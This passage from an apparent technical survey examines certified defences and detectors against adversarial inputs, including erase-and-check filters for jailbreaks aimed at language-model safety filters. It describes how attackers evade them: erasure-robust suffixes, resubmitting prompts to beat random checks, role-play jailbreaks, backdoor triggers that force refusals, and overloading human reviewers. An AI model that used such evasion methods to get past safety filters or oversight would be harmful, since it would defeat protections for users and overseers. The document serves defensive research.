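The measured rate of over 90% suggests that several versions usually triggered the filter, or about six if the number was the same for every prompt. This can happen if erasing part of the suffix is enough to stop it from working, or if a request is still recognisable without its last few words.

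An attacker who knows about RandEC can use a suffix of the full 20 tokens, so that only the version with all 20 erased is free of the attacker's text. If the attacker also finds a suffix that still fools the filter after any shorter erasure, only that version triggers the filter, and RandEC misses 70% of such attacks. Resubmitting the prompt gives the attacker another chance, because RandEC draws a new random sample each time. The full check would catch the attack every time, and it needs only 21 filter runs.

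In each round, GreedyEC tries deleting each remaining token separately and keeps the one deletion that most increases the filter's score for "harmful". It rejects the prompt as soon as that score exceeds the score for "safe". It can be run without knowing where the attacker put the extra tokens. For a 15-token request with a 20-token suffix, nine rounds take about 280 filter runs, whereas examining every set of up to nine deletions would take over 100 million.

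Nine deletions can't remove a 20-token suffix, so on the longest suffixes GreedyEC never recovers the original prompt. It catches these attacks because they stop working when a few of their tokens are missing. The proof for the full check therefore gives no reason to expect GreedyEC to catch a suffix designed to survive deletions.

GradEC multiplies the filter's numerical representation of each token by a weight between 0 and 1. It then uses the filter's gradients to adjust the weights so that the text looks more harmful to the filter. After each step, it rounds the weights, erases the tokens with weight 0 and runs the filter on the remaining text. GradEC was the slowest and least accurate of the three variants. It also requires a filter whose gradients the defender can compute, which excludes most filters offered as an online service.

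Kumar and colleagues tested all three variants only against suffix attacks, for which the full check already takes little computation. RandEC reduces the work from 21 filter runs to seven, while GreedyEC increases it. A faster search would be more useful against attacks that scatter their tokens through the prompt, but they report no detection rates for that case and knew of no such attack.

The attacks were not adaptive, because the automated search optimised the suffixes to fool DistilBERT alone and took no account of the erasures. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a large difference between non-adaptive and adaptive attacks on another defence, which rejects prompts containing improbable text. An attack optimised against the language model alone succeeded 8% of the time, but one optimised for the same number of steps against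 the whole defended system succeeded 88% of the time. The paper does not test the erase-and-check variants, and no adaptive test of them appears to have been published.

### Certificates for replaced tokens

Chen and colleagues certify a safety filter against attackers who replace tokens instead of adding them. In one version of their method, they make many copies of the prompt, mask each token with probability β and measure the share of copies that the filter flags.

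Suppose the filter flags a share p of the original prompt's copies, and the attacker replaces d tokens. In a share βᵈ of the copies, all d of those positions are masked, so the attacker's changes are invisible. In the worst case, every copy that the filter fails to flag belongs to this group. At least

βᵈ − (1 − p)

of the altered prompt's copies are then still flagged, if this number is positive. As with erase-and-check, the guarantee comes from versions that no longer contain the attacker's tokens.

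With β = 0.1 and two replaced tokens, the group makes up only 1% of the copies. If p is 99.5%, the filter is guaranteed to flag at least 0.5% of the altered prompt's copies. The check therefore has to reject a prompt when a tiny share of its copies is flagged, and Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 4.6 copies in 100,000. In a selection of their results, raising the threshold to 10% reduced the average certified radius to zero.

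A second version replaces tokens with random ones instead of masking them. On 50 AdvBench requests, it certified an average of 2.02 replaced tokens with GPT-4o as the filter and 1.54 with Llama-3-8B. These numbers are small partly because the requests are short. Chen and colleagues estimate that an attacker can replace 2.12 tokens on average before a request might lose its harmful meaning. When they repeated each request five times, that estimate rose to 14.6, but the certified number for Llama-3-8B rose only to 6.62 at best.

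They also report an average of 6.41 for attacks on text at the end of the prompt. This figure counts replaced tokens within a region they had padded in advance, so it does not mean the filter withstands any six-token suffix, and it can't be compared directly with the 20-token guarantee of erase-and-check.

Each certificate used a million copies of the prompt. A live check could use fewer, but only about one copy in 22,000 is flagged for a prompt at the threshold. The check would need about 65,000 copies for a 95% chance of getting at least one flagged copy. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts, but they do not report a false-alarm rate on separate harmless prompts.

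### Certificates that assume fragile attacks or average prompts

SmoothLLM is a defence that randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt, sends each copy to the language model and follows the majority outcome. Its original guarantee, restated in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), assumes that an attack always fails if at least k characters of its suffix change. In that work's example, the prompt has 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the characters alters 16, with about nine in the suffix on average, so if k is five, the attack fails on nearly every copy.

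Real attacks sometimes still work after such changes. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) therefore allows an attack to succeed with probability up to ε after k changes, and proposes estimating ε from data. This assumption is more realistic, but an estimate from known attacks may not hold for an attacker who looks for a suffix that is more robust to changes. Erase-and-check requires no assumption about the suffix except its length.

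Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested ProxC, their one-pass substitute for randomized smoothing, on a text task, classifying news articles by topic while an attacker inserts tokens. Full smoothing certified 89.3% of articles against one inserted token and 61.8% against three. ProxC approved 70.7% and 23.9%, respectively, and its rate of wrong approvals stayed below the 5% limit.

This average limit would guarantee much less for a safety filter, because if only 1% of prompts were harmful, the check could miss every one and still meet the limit.

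### Tests on language models

*SoK* also tested erase-and-check against nine jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a language model to answer requests it should refuse. With the check in place, the attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 21% of the time on average. Three never succeeded, and the most successful worked 46% of the time. These results are consistent with the guarantee, because many jailbreaks do more than add a few tokens to a request that the filter recognises as harmful.

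Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, studied attacks written in fluent language, such as role-play scenarios. They collected 100 such prompts, mostly from public sources, and tried them on six open-weight models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. The attacks succeeded 13.33% of the time without a defence and 13.16% of the time with the suffix version of erase-and-check, whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

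Some details suggest that the program did not follow the published rule. A check that only rejects prompts can't raise the success rate of attacks, yet the rate rose from 0% to 11% on one model and from 0% to 4% on another. Random variation between runs could explain part of this. Pratap and colleagues also count 91 successful attacks in which every erased version was "unsafe". If the filter assigned those labels, erase-and-check should have rejected all 91 prompts.

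The measured success rate is therefore weak evidence about how well erase-and-check works, but their explanation of why it can fail is sound. A role-play prompt may spread the harmful request through a long story or never state it plainly. In that case, erasing any number of tokens from the end doesn't leave a prompt that the filter recognises as harmful.

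## Attackers who know the check

An attacker who knows how a system checks its inputs can look for a manipulated input that passes, or make the check refuse so many inputs that the people or programs that handle the refused inputs can't keep up. In this section, a miss is an adversarial example that the check accepts, and a false alarm is a clean input that it refuses.

### Wrong labels with large certificates

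A certificate of radius r rules out only attacks of size up to r, and a larger change isn't necessarily easier to see. For example, smoothly darkening part of a photograph can make a large L2 change that few people would notice.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, based an attack on this idea. Their Shadow Attack penalises changes that people tend to notice, such as abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels and shifts in colour, but sets no limit on the L2 or L∞ size of the change. It also moves the image deep into a wrong class, where the certifier will issue a large radius. Against randomized smoothing, this means finding an image whose noisy copies nearly all get the same wrong label.

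The table gives average certified L2 radii for the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues.

| Data and noise σ | Natural images | Wrongly labelled attack images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

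Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attack images had larger radii on average, but at the two higher noise levels on ImageNet they had much smaller ones. To save time, the researchers tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels there, so a full search might have found larger radii.

An attacked image can have a larger certified radius than the original without contradicting the theorem. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has a certified radius of 0.47 and its attacked version, which gets a different label, has one of 0.65. The certified balls around the two images can't overlap, because any image in both would need both labels. The attacker must therefore have moved the image by at least 1.12. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 colour values, that changes each by only about five steps out of 255.

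An exact check would pass these attack images too, because they really are robust, so a closer approximation of the certificate doesn't help. Raising the threshold doesn't help either. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, a threshold of 0.65 would still accept about half of the attack images, and it would reject about 78% of the natural images if their radii followed a normal distribution.

The attack also worked on CROWN-IBP, which trains networks to have tight bounds under the L∞ norm. Across eight large CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 2/255, an average of 46% of natural images were correctly labeled and certified, while 50% of attack images were mislabeled and certified. At 8/255, the shares were 29% and 33%. The paper's text gives the attack's success rate at 2/255 as roughly 15%, which conflicts with its table. Marro and Lombardi proved that an exact check can be extremely hard to evade, but their proof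 concerns the worst case and evidently offers these networks little protection against larger changes.

Certificates can even help an attacker who wants to make a small change. The model gives every input within the certified radius the same label, so the attacker only needs to search outside it. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses certificates in its search. The attack produced the smallest adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%.

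### Forcing the check to refuse

It is easier for an attacker to make a check reject an input than to make it accept a wrong label. An attacker who can change an input by up to ρ can make an exact check with radius ε reject any clean input within ε + ρ of the decision boundary.

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measured forced refusals on a different kind of check. Its monitor protects a language-model agent that schedules machine maintenance. A separate network predicts each machine's remaining life from sensor readings, and the monitor refuses physically implausible predictions, such as an increase in remaining life. The monitor refused 2.7% of clean readings, but an attacker who manipulated the readings forced refusals on 96.1% of queries. Such a jump in the refusal rate reveals the attack but doesn't restore the service.

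An attacker who can influence training doesn't need to compute a separate change for every input. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, planted backdoors that make a linear-bound certifier fail whenever an image contains a small trigger pattern. Images without the trigger keep their labels and nearly all their certificates, so the usual tests don't detect the backdoor.

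They considered two kinds of attacker. One trains the network, as a supplier of finished networks does, and makes the certifier's bounds too weak to certify images with the trigger. The other can only add training data, and adds randomly labeled images that contain the trigger. The network can't learn a consistent label for such images, so its margins on them tend to be too small to certify. In the main experiments, these images made up 1% of the training data.

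| Network and L∞ radius | Attacker's access | Certified, ordinary images | Certified, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, normal training, 0.02 | 1% added data | 86.6% | 15.6% |
| Digits, trained for certification, 0.02 | 1% added data | 97.2% | 33.8% |
| Digits, trained for certification, 0.05 | 1% added data | 94.8% | 93.6% |
| Digits, trained for certification, 0.05 | control of training | 94.1% | 0.0% |
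| Traffic signs, trained for certification, 0.005 | 1% added data | 82.2% | 40.8% |

The third row may be the worst outcome in the table, although it looks like a failed attack. Average accuracy on images with the trigger fell to 8.8% across the five digit-recognition networks trained for certification, one for each radius. The network for the largest radius therefore probably certified wrong labels for most of these images instead of refusing them. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that training for certification rewards stable labels so strongly that the network produces one even when the training labels are random.

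The published summaries make the attack with added data look stronger than the detailed results do. The 2021 abstract says that 1% of added data lowered the certified share by up to 95 percentage points, but that drop comes from the attacker who controlled the training. The largest drop from added data was about 85 points. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2023), the final version of the paper, reports that 1% of added data can cause refusals for up to 100% of inputs with the trigger. The 2021 results also include refusal rates of 100%, but only for digit networks that certified at most 34% of images with the trigger when there was no attack.

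### Limiting the refusals

Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing defences against backdoors. One removes the 75% of neurons in one layer that are least active on clean data, then briefly retrains the network. This raised the certified share of images with the trigger from 15.6% to 38.0%, still far below the 90.8% for ordinary images. The other two defences detected no backdoor, because they rely on signs that a trigger shifts images towards one label, and this trigger has no target label.

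The researchers advise operators to build a fallback that can handle every input, since an attacker can trigger it at will. They also call for guaranteed limits on how often an attacker can force a refusal. A global Lipschitz bound already provides such a limit for small changes to the input, because moving an input by some distance reduces its certified radius by at most that distance. On CIFAR-10, the best LipNeXt network correctly labeled 55.8% of images with a certified L2 radius of at least 108/255. If the check requires a radius of 36/255, an attacker who can change each image by up to 72/255 can't force a refusal on any of these images, and so can raise the refusal rate from its normal 11–18% to at most 44.2%.

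This limit doesn't cover visible triggers, which usually change an image by much more than the limit allows. Linear relaxations have no equally simple limit, because their bounds can become looser as the input changes.

If the fallback is a person, even a modest rise in the refusal rate can cause long delays. Suppose a system receives 600 inputs an hour and refuses 5% of them, sending 30 cases an hour to a reviewer. Each case takes 90 seconds on average, so the reviewer can handle 40 an hour. If cases arrive at random and review times vary a lot, the standard queueing formula gives an average time from refusal to decision of 1/(40 − 30) hours, or six minutes.

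| Refusal rate | Cases per hour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | average time to decision 6 minutes |
| 6.5% | 39 | average time to decision 1 hour |
| 10% | 60 | 160 cases waiting after 8 hours |
| 50% | 300 | 2,080 cases waiting after 8 hours |
| 96% | 576 | 4,288 cases waiting after 8 hours |

Raising the refusal rate from 10% to 96% increases the backlog at the end of the day from four hours' work to 107 hours' work. An attacker can overload the reviewer without controlling most of the traffic. Sending 12 extra inputs an hour that the check always refuses would raise the reviewer's load to 42 cases an hour, two more than the reviewer can handle, and the queue would grow without limit. If the operator then approved waiting cases without review to clear the queue, the attacker could also get adversarial examples through.

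### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting adversarial examples and labeling them correctly differ by at most a factor of two in the radius, if computing time doesn't matter. Detection seems easier because the detector only has to refuse the input.

A detector here means a classifier that may also refuse. It is robust at a clean input x for radius ε if it gives x the correct label and, for every point within ε of x, either gives the correct label or refuses. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that never refuses:

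1. Run the detector on the received input x̂. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it refuses, search for any point within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and return that point's label.
3. If there is no such point, return a random label.

Suppose the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, to x̂. The search in step 2 always succeeds, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any point the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x. The detector accepted that point, so its label must be correct.

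For example, let ε = 1 and let the clean input be 0, with label A. The detector returns A between −0.2 and 0.2, rejects everything else up to a distance of 1, and returns B beyond that. If the attacker submits 0.45, the detector rejects it. The search covers −0.05 to 0.95, where the only accepted points have label A, so the new classifier returns A. If the attacker submits 0.6, the search covers 0.1 to 1.1 and may find a point labelled B. The guarantee therefore holds only up to a distance of ½. Error-correcting codes follow the same rule, since sending each bit three times lets the receiver detect two flipped copies but correct only one.

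Conversely, a classifier that is robust at radius ε/2 can be turned into a detector with an exact robustness check, which refuses every input that has a differently labelled point within ε/2. If the classifier is robust at x, no attack on x of size up to ε can get a wrong label accepted. The midpoint between x and the attacked input is within ε/2 of both, so it would need both labels, as in the proof by Leino and colleagues.

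### What the reduction says about published detectors

The new classifier uses the detector unchanged and needs no further training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. If so, a detector that works at ε is as surprising as an ordinary classifier that is equally robust at ε/2. This is a judgement about current methods, and it would be wrong if somebody found a way to gain robustness from slow computation alone.

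To compare a detector with known classifiers, Tramèr uses a lower bound on the robust accuracy that its published figures imply:

100% − false alarms − misses − ordinary classification error.

One CIFAR-10 detector had a 20% false alarm rate, missed at most 19% of L2 attacks of size 4, and had 5% error on ordinary inputs. Together, these rates imply a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy against attacks of size 2, where the best known classifier reached 10%. Of the 14 detectors examined, 12 implied classifiers more robust than the best known ones.

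| Detector's data and radius | Robust accuracy implied | Best known classifier at half the radius |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

The last row shows the step-counting detector of Yu and colleagues, which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had already circumvented in 2020. Its implied accuracy is barely above the best known accuracy, so a detector can fail even when this figure is plausible. When the figure is implausible, the usual explanation is that the detector has been tested only against weak attacks, though the figure alone doesn't prove that the detector fails.

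The same calculation applies to the 2026 ImageNet comparison of A²D with Zhang and colleagues' centroid detector. Assuming an ordinary error of 20%, the rates at an L2 radius of 1.0 imply about 62% for A²D and 53% for the centroid detector. The best classifier in Tramèr's list reached 54% at half that radius, though newer ones may do better. A²D's figure is high for a detector that has faced only limited adaptive attacks, though neither figure is absurd.

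The reduction doesn't rule out fast detectors. Step 2 requires a search as hard as attacking the detector, so a fast detector yields only a slow classifier. Certified methods show that fast detection near the limit is possible. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, which implies a slow detector with 39% at 8/255. A separately designed fast detector reached 37% at 8/255.

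### Testing the classifier and the check together

An evaluator measuring misses has to search for a single input that both gets a wrong label and passes the check. An attack on the classifier alone usually returns one wrongly labelled point per image, and the check may catch that point but accept other wrongly labelled points nearby. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes attacks that bypassed ten detectors, many of which failed even against attackers who didn't know about them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested a language-model defence and confirmed that an attack can achieve much more when it targets the whole defended system.

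If the check runs its own search, as Counter-Attack and the neighbour detector do, the attack has to include that search. Step counts and votes have no useful gradient, so the evaluator needs a smooth substitute, such as the average loss over noisy copies that Ghiasi and colleagues used. If the check makes random choices, the evaluator should also allow repeated submissions. An input that passes 5% of the time has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts. The evaluator should attack the deployed program, since software bugs can produce certificates that the theorem doesn't justify.

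A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, as the neighbour detector's results on CIFAR-10 showed. An evaluator should set the threshold on clean inputs, measure false alarms on other clean inputs, and keep that threshold for every attack. The evaluator should also report misses both as a share of successful attacks and as a share of all attempts, because the second figure looks low whenever most attacks fail to change the label.

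The attack also needs testing, for example by increasing the allowed change until some attack must succeed. Tramèr mentions a detector that missed at most 5% of attacks on handwritten digits for L2 changes of up to 8.9. That is much more than the average distance from an image to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often submit that genuine image instead. The low miss rate therefore shows that the attack was too weak. Zhao and colleagues' adaptive test of A²D on digits allowed changes nearly as large, so its perfect detection rate is probably misleading for the same reason.

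Arunkumar and colleagues met several of these requirements in 2026. Their attacker knew the monitor's thresholds and rules. They capped refusals of clean readings at 5% and measured 2.7%. At that setting, the monitor reduced the reach of undetected attacks from 52.9% to 4.6% on healthy machines and from 15.1% to zero on failing ones. They could calculate the strongest undetected attack exactly because the predictions the monitor accepts at any moment form a single interval. The set of inputs a robustness check accepts rarely has such a simple shape, so evaluators usually have to rely on a search that may miss the strongest attack.

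If an evaluation counts only misses, a check that an attacker can force to refuse every input would still get a perfect score. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) proposes a loss that penalizes both wrong labels and refusals caused by the attacker. The penalty for a refusal can depend on how far the attacker moved the input, so an evaluator can penalize refusals after tiny changes more than refusals after large ones.
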